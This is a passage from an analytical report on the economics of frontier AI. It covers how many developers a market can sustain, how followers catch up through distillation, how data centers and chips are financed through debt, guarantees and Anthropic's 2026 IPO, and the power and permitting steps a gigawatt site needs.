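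So far the evidence favours self-financing, at least for a leading developer whose products sell. In one half-year, Anthropic's revenue was nearly twice its compute spending, even though most of that compute went to research. In the third quarter, even with costly short-term compute, its operating loss was only about 3% of revenue. This is one company in a period of extraordinary growth, and OpenAI's 2025 accounts look quite different. A developer like Anthropic is more likely to need rescuing because its sales fall or it stops releasing its best models than because a training run becomes too expensive.

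## Will rising costs leave fewer companies at the frontier?

A frontier developer needs a large enough share of the market to earn back the fixed cost of research and training, and shares shrink as more companies compete. Economists have a standard model of how many firms can survive under these conditions.

### How many firms a market can carry

The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* derive the result from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms sell identical products, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price p falls as total output X rises:

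p = 1 − X / S

S is the size of the market. Production itself costs nothing, but each firm must pay a fixed cost F to enter. If each of n firms produces whatever earns it the most, given what the others produce, it makes S / (n + 1) units. The price settles at 1 / (n + 1), and each firm earns S / (n + 1)² before paying F. Profit falls this steeply because another firm both takes customers and pushes down the price. Firms keep entering until the profit only just covers F, so

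n + 1 = √(S / F)

With S = 1 and F = 1/64, the market carries seven firms. A market four times as large would carry fifteen. Suppose that F now grows 3.5 times a year, the current estimate for the cost of training runs:

| Growth of the market | Firms today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 times a year | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
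| 4 times a year | 7 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

If the market only doubles, the number of firms falls from seven to five, then to three or four, then to two. If the market grows as fast as the cost, no firm has to leave, however expensive training becomes, because the number of firms depends only on the ratio of market size (S) to training cost (F).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown more than 3.5-fold a year since the start of 2025, so the lower rows look closer to recent experience than the top row. But the two leaders may have taken some of those sales from other developers, whose market would then have grown more slowly. F should also cover all the research a company needs to stay competitive, of which the final training run is a small part.

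How many firms survive also depends on how they compete. If they sell near-identical products and compete on price, even two of them will drive the price down to the cost of running the model. Neither then earns back its training costs, so only one can survive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the AI market of late 2024 as close to this, because prices barely covered running costs. Anthropic's customers now pay several times the cost of the compute that serves them, so the milder model fits better today.

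Free entry can bring in too many firms as well as too few. In the lecture notes' example with seven firms, society would be best off with three, because each newcomer pays the fixed cost again largely to take customers from the others. This is an argument for pooling training even when every firm can afford to train alone, although the model leaves out any harm from concentrated power.

### When companies choose the cost themselves

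In the top row of the table, the market could not support even one firm after five years, because a monopolist would earn slightly less than F. No company would knowingly pay more than it would earn, so the cost would have to stop rising before then. The simple model cannot account for this because it treats F as given.

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished between two kinds. Technology fixes some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, which means that firms choose how much to spend, for instance on research or advertising that makes customers willing to pay more. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) summarizes the argument. While a market is small, its growth makes room for more firms.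 Past a critical size, existing firms find it worthwhile to outspend one another on quality, and the extra revenue pays for their larger budgets instead of supporting new firms.

With Ford and Stern's illustrative values, the number of firms peaks at a little over three. In a market ten times the critical size, a fixed entry cost alone would leave room for about ten firms, but with escalating budgets their equations give fewer than three. The number never falls below about 2.6, no matter how large the market gets. They find that customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

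Frontier AI resembles this case. A developer could train its next model with the same compute as its last one, but it usually trains a much larger model because a better one wins customers. Costs then rise largely because the market is growing, and the two or three companies left can all be solvent. But companies have to guess how large the market will be when their models are ready, and they could all guess too high.

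Sunk costs can also keep struggling firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* looked at 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A producer that cannot get its money back may as well keep operating while sales cover its running costs. An AI developer's spending on past training runs is sunk, but its spending on chips is not, as long as someone else wants to rent them.

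### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra see several forces pushing AI towards a natural monopoly. A single model can write code, plan holidays and edit text, so its owner can spread the fixed costs over many industries. Customers dislike switching, and their use of the model produces some data for improving it. The most worrying force is what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with the best internal model can build the next one faster and might pull further ahead each time.

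Korinek and Vipra also give reasons why the market might stay open. The market grows as models improve, and nobody knows whether required investment or expected profits will rise faster. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, unlike a user of a social network. User data isn't the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if extra data soon becomes less useful.

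The first version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* appeared in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and found a strong tendency towards concentration. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. On a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers, the top model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth. The feedback loop was still weak in those years, so this record is little guide to how strong it will become.

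By 2026 it had become more plausible that fewer companies would remain at the frontier. That spring, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) noted that Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, the company's best model, while outsiders could get it only for security work. But the essay attributed most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead until then to early success, which had brought them customers, staff and investors.

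### Counting the field

The number of companies at the frontier depends on how close to the best model a company must come. For the end of 2025, the table below uses Epoch AI's published scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts a company at the top if its best model was within five points of the highest score, and close behind if it was within ten. For 2023, the table uses Korinek and Vipra's description. For late 2026, it uses the two leaders' scores and the next five companies in Artificial Analysis' September ranking.

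| Date | At the top | Close behind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI | Nobody |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google |

The boundaries are approximate, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single leading model is around ten points wide. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon may well belong at the top. The last row lists only seven companies, so the absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba doesn't mean they have stopped competing.

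Even so, the number of companies at the frontier has not fallen steadily as costs rose. The field went from one leader to three and then perhaps back to two, with many more companies behind them than in 2023. Rising costs could explain the change since 2025, but a shortage of money is an unlikely reason for Google to have fallen behind. Second Thoughts counted five companies that could afford frontier development in spring 2026 and thought that Google, Meta and xAI had spent heavily without much success. It saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge model from Meta. But Meta's Muse Spark, released that April, was already within about four points of OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index, and by September Meta ranked third, so a rich company can evidently fall behind and recover.

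A new company can also reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and seventeen months later its Grok-2 model placed third in Korinek and Vipra's ranking. They took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Smaller entrants fared worse. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals.

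xAI itself later needed a richer parent, or at least found one. It had merged with the social network X in 2025, as The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* recounts. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. CNN (2026) reported that neither SpaceX nor xAI had had any trouble raising money from investors. Both accounts can be true, since investors were paying for xAI's plans and not for its sales.

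xAI's merger with SpaceX left the number of frontier developers unchanged and moved xAI's bills to a company with more income. Some of that income is public money, because SpaceX earns a great deal from government contracts, but those contracts are for other work and give no agency a say over xAI's training runs. The merger shows that a developer with high costs can find a private rescuer before it has to ask a government for help.

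SpaceX then rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, one of its competitors. Anthropic also gets computing from Google, which develops its own models and has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed with Google too. The seven developers are therefore not all fully independent competitors. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to cripple it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since spread their contracts over several providers, which weakens the threat. A provider that collects billions a year from a developer also has a good reason to keep it in business.

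AI chips could become more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20%. If those two started from 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years. Other developers would struggle to get chips long before that. This is Epoch AI's naive illustration, and it assumes the two keep up their recent growth for years.

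### How followers stay close

A company that is content to be a little behind needs to spend much less. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of any fixed level of AI capability falls tenfold a year. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses two, in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months or every six months, a fall of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. The essay considers both misleading, so the true rate is uncertain.

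Suppose the 3-fold figure holds, and a leader spent $1 billion on a training run last year and spends $3.5 billion on one now. A follower could now match last year's model for about $330 million, less than a tenth of the leader's current spending. The follower's bill would grow as fast as the leader's each year, so it would remain the same fraction of the leader's bill.

In a more extreme case, DeepSeek's V3.2 (December 2025) scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. The comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and the estimate of its compute is speculative.

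Followers can save money by copying leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, roughly the position of some Chinese companies, can keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Researchers who change jobs bring ideas with them, and knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months. But leaders also copy ideas from followers, and a follower that understands a new method still needs months for a training run.

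Distillation favours the follower more clearly. The follower has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models this way, using its own R1 as the stronger model. One with nearly as many parameters active at a time as R1 scored 73% on a mathematics competition, against 80% for R1. The smallest, with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1, scored 29%. Distillation needs surprisingly little data. Around 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

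Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning if it wants a model that reasons well in many settings. And it can distill only from models it can access, so a leader can prevent followers from distilling its best model by keeping that model private.

### How far behind they are

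The lag is easiest to measure for the best open-weight models, since anyone can test them. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months for 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* used results from 17 sets of tests to measure how long open models took to match each score after a closed model reached it. They were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

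The private tests are probably the better guide to real work, but they may exaggerate the gap a little. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

Hacking ability matters more to governments than most other skills, and the trend there is less clear. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that its successor, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

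### Is a close follower in the race?

A developer that falls months behind can lose customers. Second Thoughts argues that a product about eight months behind is uncompetitive, which is partly why it leaves Chinese developers out of the main race. But Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could instead be competing to offer good models cheaply, in which case they could do well for years without leading.

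A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how soon someone could overtake it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the usual figures for a follower's lag measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. We have to forecast how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level, which depends on its future compute and talent.

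Suppose a follower is four months behind and can keep up its pace on its own. If the leader pauses for three months, as in Aschenbrenner's example of a delay for safety, its lead shrinks to one month. If it pauses for six, it falls to second place. By this standard the follower is a racer even if it has hardly any customers, because it limits how long the leader can pause without losing its lead.

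If the follower gets much of its progress from distilling the leader's models, it will slow down when the leader does. Second Thoughts suggests this might happen to Chinese developers if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. The leader could then pause for longer than the lag between them and still be ahead. It could gain more time by withholding its best model from everyone, but it would have to pay for its next round of chips without revenue from that model.

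## Can private capital fund the next round of data centers?

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies therefore must raise most of the money for Anthropic's chips and buildings, usually long before they collect any rent.

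### Cash from operations

Hyperscalers have mostly paid for data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a company takes in from customers minus its running costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth curves to quarterly filings since early 2023 from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and their capital expenditure about 70%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

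The forecast was right for the group. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion from operations. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011, and a year earlier the companies had $143.5 billion left over after capex. The forecast was too optimistic about Alphabet and Meta. It had Alphabet's capex overtaking its operating cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet's did so in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over that quarter.

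Spending is still speeding up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Their guidance for all of 2026 totals $720 to $740 billion. Amazon and Google have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together are likely to reach $1 trillion.

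The companies first responded by cutting share buybacks. The five spent $13.6 billion on them in the nine months, down from $81.8 billion, Ehsan reports. That freed $68 billion, but the remaining buybacks are too small for another cut of that size.

How much outside funding the five companies will need depends mainly on how fast their capex grows. The table below takes their cash flow so far in 2026, scales it up to a full year, and assumes it grows 23% a year. It compares this with two capex scenarios. The first follows the average analyst forecast in a chart by the fund manager Vanguard, whose group of hyperscalers may differ slightly from these five. The second starts from Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for 2026 and assumes capex continues to grow at 70% a year.

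| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex that analysts expect | Shortfall | Capex growing 70% a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $890 billion | $1,100 billion | $210 billion | $1,320 billion | $430 billion |
| 2028 | $1,100 billion | $1,200 billion | $100 billion | $2,250 billion | $1,150 billion |
| 2029 | $1,350 billion | $1,100 billion | none | $3,820 billion | $2,470 billion |

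If the analysts are right, the five companies need about $310 billion in outside funding over two years, or roughly $31 billion each per year. Alphabet alone raised $41 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If capex keeps growing at 70%, the five need nearly $1.6 trillion over the same period. Each would have to raise about as much every quarter as Alphabet did in that one, and they would need far more in 2029.

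An analyst at the research firm Arete expected four hyperscalers to outspend their cash by about $600 billion through 2028, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. But his total of $1.8 trillion in capex looks low, since the same four companies are spending over $700 billion in 2026 alone.

Analysts' recent forecasts have generally been too low. Their average forecast for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The 70% path isn't absurd either, since it roughly matches what buyers would spend if sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the price per unit kept falling at its recent rate. Neither version allows for new data centers bringing in more cash than the old trend implies, which is the companies' stated reason for building them.

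### Bonds

A large company can cover a gap like this by selling bonds, which are tradable loans that it repays from its general earnings. Microsoft sold $25 billion in bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017, even though cash from its operations still covered its capital spending. Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt in the third quarter. Oracle, which has the weakest finances of the five, raised $43 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026).

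Lenders look partly at profits, and all five companies are still profitable, but those profits don't yet reflect most of the cost of this year's servers. A company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's expected life when it calculates profit, and Google assumes six years. The remaining cost will reduce profits in later years, whether or not customers still want to use the servers.

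Borrowing has also become more expensive. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the causes include inflation fears and the AI industry's huge demand for cash. Lenders worry that AI companies have borrowed too much without a clear path to profit.

### Private credit and special-purpose companies

Private credit funds lend directly to a borrower instead of buying bonds on a public market. In AI, they often lend to a special-purpose company that exists only to own one project and carry its debt. If the project fails, the lenders can take its buildings or chips, but they normally have no claim on the other property of the technology company behind the project.

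Meta has used such companies for data centers in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Meta is putting in 20% and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta avoids raising that money but still has to pay rent, so the arrangement mostly postpones the expense.

These structures matter most to developers, which own little property and have short financial histories. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic used them. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

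About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips. A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo. It buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, already mounted in racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and principal. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets much larger than the amount the delivered equipment is meant to secure.

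Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover part of the lenders' loss on most of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, then to the B lenders. Broadcom covers any shortfall for the A1 and A2 lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

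The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Not all of that saving comes from Broadcom's backing, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $31 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get everything back without Broadcom's help, while the B lenders would get $1 billion of their $4.5 billion. The B lenders would therefore have asked for more interest than the A2 lenders even without Broadcom's backing, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit on what the backing is worth to investors.

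The gap in interest rates also doesn't show how much money lenders would provide. They risked $4.5 billion on Anthropic's promise and the value of the chips, but nobody tested whether they would have risked $34.5 billion on the same terms.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A separate company owns each site and borrows to build it. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the finished buildings, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that promise, the debt at one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests lenders are worried about late construction and the conditions on Google's promise, which takes effect only when each lease begins.

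Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. By May, annualized revenue was more than $47 billion, about five times the level at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The near-term evidence for this is strong, because lenders committed several years' worth of Anthropic's revenue in the expectation of growth that has so far occurred. But Anthropic was the industry's fastest-growing large developer, and it still needed the backing of two richer companies.

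Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a programme for several developers that will total more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of the debt as in that deal, it would have to guarantee about $600 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid. Epoch AI expects later deals to get easier as lenders see payments arrive, and lenders may then accept less backing. If they don't, the programme will probably need other guarantors besides Broadcom.

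### Selling shares

Money from selling shares is the safest to rely on in a slump because the company doesn't have to repay it. On November 18 Anthropic priced its first public offering at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised a record $81 billion. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares Ortutay reports, raising $79 billion before fees. It also expected to raise $26 billion privately from Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026).

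The public offering covers little more than a year of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. Those obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

About $452 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due by the end of 2030, with payments averaging $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute. To make those payments at the same ratio, it would need revenue of about $213 billion a year, some 2.6 times its current rate. Anthropic would reach that in less than a year if revenue kept growing as fast as it did in early 2026, but it would take more than four years if sales grew 25% a year, as they might at a mature technology company.

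Established companies are selling shares too. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way in 2026, as The Decoder reported, and Musk's SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June. With Anthropic's offering, that makes more than $240 billion from three companies in one year. The hardware for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030, in the projection that put its cost at $200 billion, would take less than that. (Not all the money behind AI developers is strictly private, since the investment funds of Gulf states also buy their shares.)

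### The autumn of 2026

Investors became more cautious that autumn. In late October, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and profit missed expectations. Its shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13% and reducing the company's value by $500 billion, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index, which includes most large American technology companies, fell 5.5%, The Next Web reported. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Ortutay writes that several technology companies withdrew plans to sell shares to the public.

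Anthropic went public during this period. Its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were 45% above that level. So far, investors have become more selective about AI companies but have not abandoned them.

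OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Parekh's higher November figure of roughly $70 billion matches what Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) says OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of the year. OpenAI's $750 billion of compute commitments equal fifteen years of revenue at $50 billion a year, compared with about eleven at $70 billion.

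Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. According to Huxiu, OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

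OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at this rate if all of it is available to spend. Two months of flat revenue are also weak evidence of a lasting stall, since they followed a quarter of nearly 50% growth, and Forlini attributes them partly to a model that customers disliked. Comparing OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's makes OpenAI look smaller than it is because, according to You and Bye, Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

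Still, the news affected companies beyond OpenAI. On December 4, the day Forlini's report appeared, Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 12%. A difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's former chief executive caused some of the declines.

### Guarantees that could fail together

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google also owns Anthropic shares and backs Fluidstack's rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could lose a huge customer and much of the value of its shares, and might owe money to Fluidstack's lenders. Broadcom would face claims on its $29 billion promise just as demand for the chips it supplies was falling. That fall in demand would also reduce the resale value of the racks that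 secure the debt.

A guarantee protects lenders only if the guarantor can pay when the borrower can't. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of default and its guarantor has a 2% chance. If the two risks are unrelated, both fail 0.2% of the time. If half of the guarantor's failures coincide with the developer's because the same AI slump ruins both, they fail together 1% of the time. The guarantor is then five times as likely to be unable to pay when the developer defaults.

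Google and Broadcom could probably pay in full for Anthropic's current deals. The more likely danger is that after one large default, they and similar companies would refuse to back new debt. Developers that had not defaulted would then find it harder to finance their next data centers.

Outsiders can't easily judge how large these risks are. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the debt on Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom's guarantee of it, from four other companies' filings.

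Some contracts also last much longer than the equipment they serve. Anthropic leases chips for five years but has signed some power and data center agreements for twenty, according to Global Data Center Hub. Whoever finances a power plant for one of these sites is betting that Anthropic will still be paying after several generations of chips.

### "No federal bailout"

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government could take on some of this risk. She told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking for help from banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to pay for chips. She said a guarantee, which she called a "backstop," would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against the same chips.

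Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had made her point unclear. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the government's part was to make permits and power easier to get.

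Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In late October, the company had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The loan guarantees and the tax credit would be state support without giving officials any say over a model.

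The episode is better evidence that developers value a guarantee than that they need one. A company that can afford expensive loans may still want cheaper ones. A year after the episode, private investors were still lending to OpenAI's main rival without federal help.

Sacks's refusal depends on other companies being able to step in, so it would be harder to repeat if only two were left at the frontier, or if all of them got into trouble together. Later that month, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Governments often give such reasons when they rescue an industry.

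### If the money runs short

If a leading developer can't raise enough money for its next round of data centers, it could slow down, merge with another developer, sell itself to a hyperscaler or turn to a government.

The easiest option for a developer is to slow down. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and put off buying the chips, according to Global Data Center Hub. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center, so a developer that leaves part of a building empty for a year can delay much of the bill. It would still owe the minimum payments it had already promised.

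The analysts' forecasts assume that spending growth will slow across the industry. Vanguard expects capex to grow 87% in 2026 but only 9% in 2028. Private money is sufficient in that forecast largely because of this slowdown. People who expect private finance to be enough and people who expect it to hold AI back may therefore be predicting the same slowdown.

A developer that runs short of money could merge with another developer. The merged company would need only one research programme and one final training run for each new model, which would save money every year. But it would inherit both developers' contracts for chips and buildings. SpaceX could rescue xAI because SpaceX had other income and could raise money for both companies. Two developers that were both short of money would gain much less from merging.

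**A hyperscaler could buy a developer.** Microsoft was worth nearly $3.9 trillion at the end of October and could pay with its own shares. If it bought OpenAI, it would also take on losses that use about $45 billion of cash a year. Microsoft's operations generated $18.6 billion in cash after capex in the third quarter, an annual rate of $74 billion, so it could cover those losses for now. That margin is shrinking, since Microsoft expects capex of more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

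Anthropic would be much harder to buy. It was worth around $2.2 trillion at its early December share price, so a buyer could probably afford it only after a crash. A company that had guaranteed a developer's debts would have a reason to bid, because it might lose more by letting the developer fail. Competition authorities could object to any of these purchases, though they tend to be more lenient when the alternative is bankruptcy.

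**A government could rescue the developer.** Of the four outcomes, only this one leads to state-backed racing. Anyone who predicts such a race from rising costs must therefore explain why the developer would refuse to slow down, why no company would buy it, and why a government would think it worth saving.

A cash shortage at one developer probably won't meet these conditions, because its rivals and suppliers would still have money. An industry-wide slump is more likely to meet them, because potential buyers would also be short of cash and officials would have more to lose by not intervening. But such a slump would come from disappointing revenue or frightened lenders, and it could happen even if training costs had stopped rising.

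Even then, a government might rescue the lenders but let the developer fail, and that alone would not make the race state-backed. Insurers and banks hold some of the debt behind AI data centers, and a government that feared a financial crisis could cover their losses while another owner took over the chips.

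## Do electricity, grid access and permits draw states into AI development?

A developer that has raised the money for a data center still needs electricity and permits. It can buy land, turbines and cables from other companies, but only a government can approve zoning or issue an air permit. Developers would therefore have to deal with public officials even if investors could cover the full cost.

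### How a gigawatt site gets power

The developer first buys land from a private owner or leases it from a government. A city or county usually has to zone the land for a data center, and construction needs building and environmental permits.

The developer then asks the local utility or regional grid operator for a connection. Engineers model the grid with the new site added, including the hours when other customers use the most power, to find which lines and substations would overload. Developers also file requests for sites they may never build, which slows everyone else. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study cites industry insiders who say two-thirds of data center requests vanish when developers have to pay for them.

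If the existing lines can't carry the load, a utility has to build new ones. It needs approval for the route, the right to cross other people's land, and transformers, which in North America now take more than two years on average to arrive.

New power plants also have to wait in a queue. According to the Carnegie study, the median American project in 2024 waited thirty months for approval and then took another thirty-five to start operating. A large data center takes only about two years to build, so the chips can be ready long before the power plant.

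Developers usually get around the grid queue by burning gas on site. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee has about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. Such equipment normally arrives in one to two years, which lets a data center open a year or more sooner. But on-site power costs more than grid power in most places, and the developer needs spare turbines or batteries in case a turbine fails. Large turbines now take two to three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold all it can make through 2028. Most operators therefore treat on-site gas as a temporary source until their grid connection is ready.

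| Step | What a company can buy | What needs a public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A site from a willing seller | Zoning, or a lease if the land is public |
| Construction | Builders and equipment | Building and environmental permits |
| Grid connection | The study and the upgrades | The rules for studies and charges |
| Transmission | Lines and transformers | The route, and who pays |
| Generation | A power plant | An air permit or a nuclear licence |
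| On-site gas | Turbines and fuel | An air permit, and approval for any new interstate pipeline |

Organizations outside government run some of the steps in the table. PJM, for example, isn't a government agency, but it operates the grid in all or part of thirteen states and studies the connection requests there. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has to approve PJM's rules.

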